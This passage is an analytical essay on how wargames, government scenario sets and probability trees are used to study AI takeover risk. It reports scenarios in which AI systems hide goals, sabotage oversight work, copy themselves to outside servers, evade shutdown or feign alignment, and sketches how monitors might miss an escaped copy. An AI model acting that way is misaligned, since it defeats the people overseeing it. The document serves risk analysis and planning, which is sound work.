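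The players also thought of responses they had no means of carrying out. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off, or how much harm a shutdown would do. They wished they had backup systems for essential services and an existing back channel to China. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, making it difficult to coordinate a response. The best time to address all these problems was before the exercise began.

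In two groups, the players also disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some wanted them to, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

In other RAND exercises, advice depended on how much time the players thought they had. In one, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' sense of urgency depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

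Players showed a similar urgency in six sessions about a Chinese AI that quickly fixes the security flaws American spies have been using. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many wanted to sabotage the system or use America's remaining access before it disappeared. But they did not know whether China, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else was behind a wave of attacks on America. If it was a Chinese AI outside its operators' control, sabotage might have antagonised the government best placed to help contain it.

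RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* compares results from 26 games run from June 2025 to February 2026, with settings that include European energy and the Korean Peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games up to May 2026 and is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. In nearly all of these economic games, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. When they considered slowing down, they feared losing ground to China, and they found no easy answer.

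### What repetition adds

Repeating an exercise makes it more likely that somebody will think of an unusual option. If one group in ten would come up with a particular idea, four games have about a 34% chance of producing it, and 26 games have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁶). Planners need to hear the idea only once to start investigating it. However, more games with similar players won't help if the idea depends on knowledge that none of them have.

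Repeating an exercise with different groups can also show whether a choice comes from the situation or from one player's temperament. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, which suggests that the situation led them to that choice. But four groups are a small sample. Even if only 47% of all such groups would make this choice, all four groups in a sample would make it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

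The choice of players matters too. Of the 50 people in those four groups, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. Another 11 were current or former officials who all played in the same group, so the other three groups had only six officials between them. In one group of 12, nine were junior analysts.

Smith and colleagues say they wanted participants with varied experience because the effects of AGI are so uncertain, and that they kept the exercise short so that more people could take part. This design is good for collecting ideas but is a weaker guide to what a real Principals Committee would do, since its members would have different experience and would probably know one another well.

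### How the rules shape the endings

In Adler's game, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from the team behind that scenario ran the session. Games with this rule can't test whether the forecast is right, and when most of them end with superintelligence, the rule explains much of the result. *AI 2027* also drew on earlier exercises, and the current exercise starts from *AI 2027*, so treating the two as independent evidence would count some of the same assumptions twice.

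The dice can have just as much influence. Suppose they give the AI misaligned goals in half of all games, and the AI takes over in 80% of those games and in none of the others. Takeover then happens in 40% of games. If the organisers changed the odds of misalignment to one in six, the figure would fall to about 13%, even if every player behaved as before. A published takeover rate would therefore be hard to interpret without the odds of misalignment used in the game.

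Facilitators also have to judge whether a plan works. In 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy in a huge American war game called Millennium Challenge and sank 16 warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the rest of the exercise. The later result therefore no longer showed whether the fleet could have survived.

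War games about conventional weapons can use known ranges and speeds, but nobody has comparable figures for how well a superintelligence could persuade a president. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could, which suggests that games may make AI too easy to beat. However, a facilitator may also let an AI persuade people too easily. The player who took part in both AI Futures variants was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as those in the games.

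Players also risk nothing when they recommend sabotage. Real officials might be more cautious because they fear retaliation, or more reckless because frightened voters are demanding action. We can't tell from the exercises which effect would be stronger.

Girven replies to such worries that RAND's goal is "not prediction but preparedness". This is a fair answer to the objection that games can't give the odds of a takeover. But preparing well requires knowing which preparations work, and players in a crisis will naturally ask for whatever they lack, whether or not it would help.

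Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future groups something earlier groups lacked, such as a way to trace the cyberattack quickly, and seeing whether it helps. This would be closer to an experiment, because the crisis would otherwise stay the same. It would also take many more games. If 50% of groups responded well without the capability and 75% responded well with it, RAND would need about 58 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes 116 games, more than twice as many as it had run across all nine scenarios by late 2025.

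## Building a set of futures from critical uncertainties

Narratives and exercises each follow one path at a time, so it's hard to tell which futures they leave out. Some governments and research groups start instead from a list of critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future but whose values nobody knows yet. They use a method called morphological analysis to combine the possible values of several factors and discard the combinations that make no sense. They then describe a few of the rest.

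### From 32 combinations to five

The British government wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, in time for an international AI safety summit that November. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials consulted more than 70 experts, identified 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each group, they chose two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On ownership, for example, a few big technology companies might control the best models, or start-ups and volunteers might run their own.

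Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The officials checked every pair of outcomes and rejected those that could hardly occur together. Each rejected pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Thirteen combinations survived. Rejecting four pairs can be enough to leave that number, so a few judgements can shape the whole set.

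Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, rather than the five most likely. The office left out largely benign futures because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios include no new action by the UK government. The five futures are therefore all troubling by design, which is not evidence that good ones are unlikely.

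### The five futures of 2026

The Government Office for Science updated the set in June 2026 and now uses six uncertainties, because it separated job losses from how widely people use AI. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A 1 for capability still means AI that is much better than today's, and a 5 for security still allows for some malicious use.

| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
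|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, and criminals exploit these open models. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and allied countries agree on safety standards. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

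Take-Off is the scenario that comes closest to a takeover. AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost every intellectual task. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems. China has nationalised its AI companies and is close behind. Governments behave recklessly because even a small lead might let a rival disable their defences with cyberattacks.

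During training, the leading system acquires hidden goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check. Leaders dismiss the safety concerns because of the race and give the system control over critical infrastructure. Managers still sign off on major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

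The narrative stops in 2030, before any takeover. In a short outlook to 2040, the office warns that AI systems might use cyberattacks, dangerous science or the persuasion of powerful people to keep or extend their power, and that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence. It leaves open whether people could still regain control in 2030.

Two other scenarios involve some of the same danger. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which gather resources, run many copies of themselves and evade shutdown, even though the scenario's capability score is only 1. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, people gradually lose influence as they delegate more decisions, even if the systems remain secure.

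Six five-point scales allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, so any set of five scenarios leaves out nearly all of them. The lack of a scenario that combines the most capable AI with better cooperation matters a good deal for takeover. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation, so readers can't tell from the set whether more cooperation would have prevented the misalignment. The 2023 set had two scenarios with a capability score of 5, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a 4. The office merged them because they overlapped, which removed the only future with extremely capable and fairly safe AI.

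### Eight futures for a takeover

A smaller example makes the effect of such choices easier to see. Suppose we choose three uncertainties:

- Progress is fast if AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence within a year, and slow if this takes ten years or more.
- Cooperation is strong if America and China enforce an agreement to advance slowly, and weak if they don't.
- Alignment is reliable if developers can give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and unreliable if they can't.

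| Future | Progress | Cooperation | Alignment | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint success | Fast | Strong | Reliable | Incoherent |
| Joint failure | Fast | Strong | Unreliable | Incoherent |
| Obedient winner | Fast | Weak | Reliable | One company or country races ahead with AI that obeys it |
| Sudden takeover | Fast | Weak | Unreliable | Misaligned AI overpowers people, as in the race ending of *AI 2027* |
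| Successful slowdown | Slow | Strong | Reliable | A deal holds while researchers solve alignment, as Plan A intends |
| Borrowed time | Slow | Strong | Unreliable | People are safe only while the deal lasts |
| Gradual handover | Slow | Weak | Reliable | Competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to obedient AI |
| Slow takeover | Slow | Weak | Unreliable | Many misaligned systems gain influence over the years |

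Joint success and joint failure are contradictory because both combine fast progress with strong cooperation, defined as both countries enforcing an agreement to go slowly. Removing them leaves six futures. If strong cooperation instead meant only that the two countries shared their safety research, both futures would be possible. Joint failure would then be important to study, because in it sincere cooperation fails to prevent a takeover.

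Removing a combination merely because it seems unlikely is a forecast, though usually an unstated one. The obedient winner, for example, looks doubtful because safety work tends to lag behind capability, as the Government Office for Science notes in its comparison of uncertainties, but that tendency doesn't make the combination contradictory. The office also notes that highly capable AI could start an arms race or could frighten countries into cooperating.

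The choice of axes also hides some futures. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI does what its operator asks, so the successful slowdown may be less safe than it looks. We could add a fourth uncertainty, whether people can still run essential services without AI. Each of the six futures would then split in two, and one of the new futures would be a successful slowdown after which nobody can overrule the AIs. If we instead dropped cooperation, only four futures would remain, and a reader might never think of a treaty.

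The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) concludes that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. Because these scenarios differ only in the pace of progress, they are useful for planning around capability but can't show how takeover depends on alignment or competition.

An axis that combines two things can also hide differences between scenarios. The UK's security score covers both whether AI obeys its operators and whether criminals can misuse it. Take-Off scores 1 even though its leading systems are hard to jailbreak. A middling score could mean that AI is obedient but criminals constantly misuse it, or that AI is hard to misuse but sometimes disobeys. These situations would need very different policies.

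### Why the UK scenarios have no UK off-ramps

The scenarios leave out new UK policies so that officials can test policies against them. If Take-Off already included a British law that reduced the danger, officials couldn't easily use that scenario to judge whether they needed the law. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) is a template with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. Officials mark each policy as robust, in need of modification or unworkable in each scenario.

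A law that lets a British regulator switch off dangerous models might be robust in Slow Burn. It would need modification in Open Frontier, where anyone can run a downloaded copy. It probably wouldn't work in Take-Off, because the most dangerous system there belongs to an American partnership and already controls critical infrastructure.

The drawback of this design is that the scenarios contain no off-ramps that depend on UK policy, although other governments do act. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes intelligence allies help set international safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenarios don't exclude UK policy completely.

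Stress-testing can also undervalue prevention. Under the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* worksheet, facilitators remind each group not to change a scenario's logic to make a policy work better. This discourages wishful thinking, but a policy that would have prevented Take-Off gets no credit if everyone must assume it has happened.

The office recommends two other exercises that partly fill this gap. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In the other exercise, they introduce a shock and ask which scenarios it makes more likely. The shock might be that safety checks agreed with the leading companies fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use.

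Officials have to supply these steps themselves because the scenarios mostly describe what the world is like in 2030. They include some dated events, such as a stock market correction in 2028, but few moments when somebody faces a choice. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads to a committee and a vote that two people could reverse. The memo in Take-Off changes nothing, and we don't learn who dismissed it or when they might have decided otherwise. The set shows that several futures are possible, but it is much less clear about what would lead to one rather than another.

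### Storylines with two endings

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes more of the decisions. Its five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off. Each has a dated storyline that splits into two endings.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by reducing 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 (2⁹) ways. The researchers ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, sorted the remaining combinations into about ten types of story, and revised these with outside experts. Stories with the same early years shared an opening until an event separated them.

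Some of the rejected combinations matter for takeover. The centre ruled out an escalating race between America and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not otherwise become a top national security priority. But a mistaken belief can also fuel an arms race, as happened with the "missile gap". The centre also set aside futures in which alignment remained unsolved but AI had not automated research, because less capable systems would be less dangerous. In the example above, ignoring alignment whenever progress was slow would remove both the "borrowed time" and "slow takeover" futures.

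The forks in the storylines vary in how useful they are for identifying interventions. In Arms race, China proposes a pause in military AI in July 2028 and links the offer to its plans for Taiwan. America refuses because neither country could check that the other was complying. In one ending, China invades Taiwan, and automated weapons retaliate within seconds. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and America accepts a fragile truce. An identifiable leader decides which path is taken, and better ways to verify a pause might have made both crises avoidable. The centre originally assumed that the race would end in war, and added the truce after expert feedback.

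In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova escapes from its developer in 2027 after a user tells it to make money quickly. Its copies collect about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before the company and the US military shut them down. The scare leads to joint safety research and an agreement between America and China not to release more capable models. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and a licensing treaty follows. In the other, alignment research falls behind and the two countries gradually return to competing.

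Governments can fund research but can't choose what researchers discover, so the outcome of this fork depends partly on luck. In the bad ending, however, developers also choose to switch to systems that no longer reason in readable text, because these perform better, and a government could have forbidden the switch.

Take-off splits into two endings too late for anyone to intervene. By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations and people merely approve their advice. In one ending, the systems continue to serve people fairly well. In the other, most of the systems were misaligned all along. In 2032, small drones assassinate dozens of leaders, and the systems, which have conflicting goals, build a joint successor. The successor takes over the world and confines people to comfortable safe zones.

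These endings differ in the AI systems' goals, which training had settled years earlier, not in anything people do in 2030. A much better opportunity to intervene comes in September 2027, when a small team at the leading company suspects that its models are only pretending to be aligned, and executives dismiss the concern. The story doesn't branch there, but it has enough detail for a reader to see that it could have.

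The Centre for Future Generations also plots its five scenarios on a simpler chart, by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Neither axis measures alignment, so the chart doesn't distinguish the takeover from the happier ending of the same scenario.

### Convergence Analysis's proposal

Convergence Analysis proposes using scenario planning to choose strategies against existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. It argues that neither AI experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably, so strategists should examine how a plan would perform in several futures instead of relying on one prediction.

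One of its examples is a grid of nine futures that combines three timelines for human-level AI (about five years, about 20 years, or business as usual) with three levels of alignment difficulty. Someone who considered each uncertainty separately might prefer a longer timeline and easier alignment. But if alignment is easy, advanced AI might do so much good that it would be better to have it sooner. Delaying AI could therefore help in some futures and do harm in others, which could be missed by testing one uncertainty at a time.

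Larger sets soon become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes work by Kilian and colleagues, who chose 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in total, giving 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the experts' answers. Morphological analysis can organise people's beliefs about AI but can't correct them. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do.

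Within each future, Convergence Analysis would judge a strategy by the paths that lead to catastrophe and the paths that avoid it, which it calls "theories of victory." It finds that researchers have written much less about the second kind. A good theory of victory has to keep working after the scenario ends. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year compounds to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a world that looks safe in 2030 may still end in catastrophe unless the risk keeps falling.

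### How people read a set of five

Five scenarios are few enough to discuss in a workshop, but readers can easily mistake a short list for a forecast. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that people can confuse scenarios with predictions. Someone who gave the five UK scenarios equal chances would put Take-Off at 20%. But the UK office also sorts them into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Giving those equal chances would put Take-Off at 33%, and the difference comes only from how the scenarios are grouped.

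Comparing scenario counts across years also doesn't show how likelihoods have changed. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set had the top capability score, and only one does in the 2026 set. A reader who treated these counts as probabilities would conclude that extremely capable AI had become half as likely, even though AI improved dramatically over those three years.

Other readers may treat the middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, as the sensible default because they assume that progress continues on its current trend, and may ignore Take-Off as an extreme. A University of Bath policy blog asks planners whether they prioritise "most likely" or "preferred" futures over the full range.

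The UK health department narrowed the range differently, by assuming that AI would be highly capable and testing its plans only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These scenarios included the most dangerous future but left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare.

The usual reply to these criticisms is that the scenarios are meant for testing policies, which doesn't require knowing how likely each scenario is. For example, if hospitals can cheaply maintain a way to operate without AI, they should probably do so even if Take-Off is unlikely.

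This is a good reply when one policy helps in some futures and does little harm in the rest, but it's weaker when different futures require opposite policies. Keeping AI out of the power grid might save lives in Take-Off, but it would lose some of the benefits of Augmented Growth. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners in this position have to decide which futures are more likely, although scenario builders disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

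## Breaking a path to takeover into causal steps

Planners who have a set of possible futures still need to know what has to happen before one of them arrives. To work this out, analysts borrow two kinds of diagram from engineers who study accidents. Both break a path into steps and show how the steps combine. Analysts can also use them to calculate the chance of an outcome from the chances of its steps, and researchers have argued for years over what that calculation implies about takeover.

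### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an event and traces what could follow. Suppose an AI system copies itself to a server outside its developer's control. The developer's monitors may detect the copy or miss it. If they detect it, the operators may or may not be able to shut it down. The tree has three outcomes, and in two of them the copy keeps running.

A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works backward. Here the top event is that the copy keeps running. This happens if the monitors miss it OR if they notice it AND the shutdown fails. The words in capitals are gates. An AND gate requires everything beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one thing. People can therefore stop an AND gate by blocking any one of its inputs, but to stop an OR gate they have to block them all.

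The chance that several steps all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the monitors miss 10% of copies, and the operators fail to shut down 20% of the copies they know about. The chance that a copy keeps running is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. We can add the two parts because no copy is both missed and noticed. When two routes can both succeed, adding them counts the overlap twice.

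The 20% applies only to copies that the monitors notice. These may be the clumsiest copies, and the operators might do much worse against the ones the monitors miss. A figure from another group of copies would give the wrong answer, even if it were accurate for that group. Most of the difficulties with takeover trees come from this part of the rule.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for the classic sudden scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. The AI becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

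Six conditions have to hold together. Three give the AI its advantage:

- Superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.

The other three make it use that advantage dangerously:

- People try to give it safe goals and fail, or don't try.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins all six, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. Some are much harder to prevent than others. Nobody can change whether superintelligence is physically possible, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Barrett and Baum draw on heavily, argues that nothing could deter an AI with such an advantage.

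Most of the safeguards are in the lower levels of the tree. Containment has two layers, limits on self-improvement and measures that restrain a system after it has become superintelligent. Developers might confine the system to answering questions, or other AIs might stop it from gaining an advantage. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either layer fails, then restate this as both layers failing. The restatement makes more sense, because a superintelligent system that stays contained has not gained control.

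Attempts to make the goals safe can fail in many more ways. Developers might try to prove mathematically that the goals are safe before launching the seed AI, shape its goals while it improves itself, or use some other approach. For each approach, Barrett and Baum list five kinds of failure: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during self-improvement, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom.

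Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate to use for some of these safeguards, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". For example, developers might build four measures into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves. Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, it becomes unsafe only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four are needed, it becomes unsafe if any of them fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Better estimates for each measure wouldn't help much while the gate remained unknown.

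The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. The event at the top of the tree is a catastrophe, and they assume that people's loss of control isn't a catastrophe in itself. If an AI permanently controlled the world and treated people well, that would therefore count as a takeover but not as the catastrophe in their tree. For takeover alone, the three conditions about the AI's advantage matter most.

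### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He asked whether they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each premise in a chain a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

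| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
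| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The chain reaches takeover at the fifth premise, so the figure for takeover is slightly higher than that for catastrophe.

Several of these probabilities depend on how people react. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to warn people before any system causes $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the fourth premise holds only if people respond badly to those warnings. He gives the fifth premise only 40%, partly because he thinks governments might ban certain systems or agree on new rules even after such damage.

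In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't account for all of that increase, because setting the first premise to 100% and leaving the others alone gives only 7.9%. At least one later premise has to rise as well, though not necessarily by much. Raising the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 55%, 75% and 55% would more than double the original result, to about 11%.

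### Two recent decompositions

The economists Growiec and Prettner use an event tree with four branches. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first ask whether AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people will arrive (p₁). If it does, it may take over the most important decisions (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human flourishing (p₃). If they don't at first, they may become harmful later, and the AI may not correct them (p₄). The chance of "doom", meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

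p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The plus sign acts as an OR gate because an AI that has taken over can be harmful from the start or become harmful later. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting of the same future. If every probability is 0.5, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner provide several sets of probabilities as illustrations, not expert estimates. In one set, called "Grok Will Know Better", takeover has an 80% chance but doom only 15%, because the AI is very likely to have good goals. In another, where every probability is 0.5, doom is slightly more likely than in the first set, but takeover has only a 25% chance. The probability of doom alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely people are to lose control.

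The order of the branches also affects what each number means. Carlsmith considers misalignment before takeover, whereas Growiec and Prettner consider it after takeover. Suppose 30% of powerful AI systems would be misaligned, and that misaligned systems take over 80% of the time while aligned ones do so 20% of the time. The chance of takeover is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Misaligned systems account for 0.24 of that, so p₃, the probability of misalignment given takeover, should be 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. Someone who used the original 30% for p₃ would seriously underestimate the danger.

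The term p₂ covers the whole struggle for control. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into handing over decisions and AI systems to seek control for their own purposes, but their formula doesn't separate the two. They also expect a takeover to be irreversible, so the formula has no branch in which people regain control.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, examines the struggle for control in more detail, but only for a fast takeover lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, identifies six conditions:

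- T1: A superintelligent AI exists.
- T2: It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it learns enough quickly (T3a).
- T4: It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something decisive (T4a).
- T5: Its knowledge and control together make it capable of catastrophe.
- T6: It quickly misuses that capability (T6a).

In logical notation, where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR, the fast route is

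T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a.

If there is a 30% chance that the AI knows enough at the start, and otherwise a 20% chance that it learns quickly, the part in the outer brackets has a chance of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If a superintelligent AI exists, and T4a and T6a each have a 50% chance given the earlier steps, the total is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11%. T5 doesn't lower the total, because in Luuk's model enough knowledge and control automatically make the AI capable. Treating T5 as a separate condition with a 50% chance would wrongly halve the result.

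Luuk thinks T3a usually fails when an AI needs new physical technology. The AI may think of an experiment in a second, but it still has to wait for the result. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that chose experiments perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish its discoveries in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one. The gap mostly reflects Luuk's choice to make each physical test take 100 times as long, so the simulation illustrates the argument but adds little independent evidence for it. The simulation also leaves out knowledge that an AI could gain by reasoning alone.

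Luuk accepts that the fast route is more plausible when everything happens inside computers, where tests are quick. In that case, requiring independent approval for important actions could slow the step from knowledge to control. But the formula gives a sufficient condition for a fast catastrophe, not a necessary one. Even if every fast route failed, an AI could still take over slowly, spending months learning what it needed and years gaining control. So even careful estimates of every step in Luuk's chain can't give the overall chance of takeover.

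### The dispute over stages

A long chain of steps can easily make takeover look improbable. If six things have to go wrong and each has an even chance, the chance that all six do is less than 2%. Carlsmith partly shares this doubt about his own argument. It seems to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster in 1961 might have listed ten things that had to go right for Americans to land on the moon by 1970 and given each a 70% chance, for a combined chance of about 3%. Americans landed in 1969. This doesn't prove that 3% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But once seven of the ten had gone right, the forecaster would have learned that the programme was well run, and 70% would probably have been too low for the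 other three.

Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every added premise pushes the answer down. The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for routes his premises miss.

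As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent. He also notes that a short argument can hide necessary steps. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the objection has to be that the probabilities are wrong or that the chain leaves out other routes.

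In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so one failure is enough for ruin. He therefore put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. In his view, the world has to give a careful organisation enough time, and researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and avoid leaking its technology.

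A long list of requirements can likewise make survival look less likely than it is. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, since a society that solves one of these problems is probably better at solving the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances. He finds little comfort in this because he expects humanity to handle AI badly, citing the American response to COVID-19.

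A calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose survival needs five things, and each has a 60% chance. If they are independent, all five happen about 8% of the time. Now suppose that there is an even chance that society turns out to be competent. A competent society achieves each requirement 90% of the time and an incompetent one 30% of the time, so the average is still 60%. Survival now has a chance of

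0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30.

If society has a 10% chance of being competent, the chance of survival falls to about 6%. This judgment about competence matters more in an argument like Soares's than the length of the list.

His list also assumes a lot. In a comment on the post, titotal, the physicist who later criticised the *AI 2027* timelines, objected that Soares never stated the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected people for scientific ability. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after about three days of playing against itself. These points make it plausible that an AI could think much better than people, but unlike winning at Go, defeating humanity might require access to factories or weapons.

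*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, uses an OR gate within a single step. It argues that an AI could quickly outperform people at science through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If that is right, refuting one advantage doesn't refute the step. But long lists of alternatives can also mislead, and the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares this problem with the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If a more careful estimate for each were 2%, the combined chance would be 18%.

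The structure of an argument can differ from the structure of the causes it describes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded by three parallel routes that catastrophic risks are manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, relied on one nested chain of premises. Yet his chain supports the claim that a single failure would be enough, because safety would have to hold without error indefinitely.

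Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures, and redrawing the tree wouldn't settle either question.

### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They begin with a short argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises fails:

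- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In the alignment story, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- In the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

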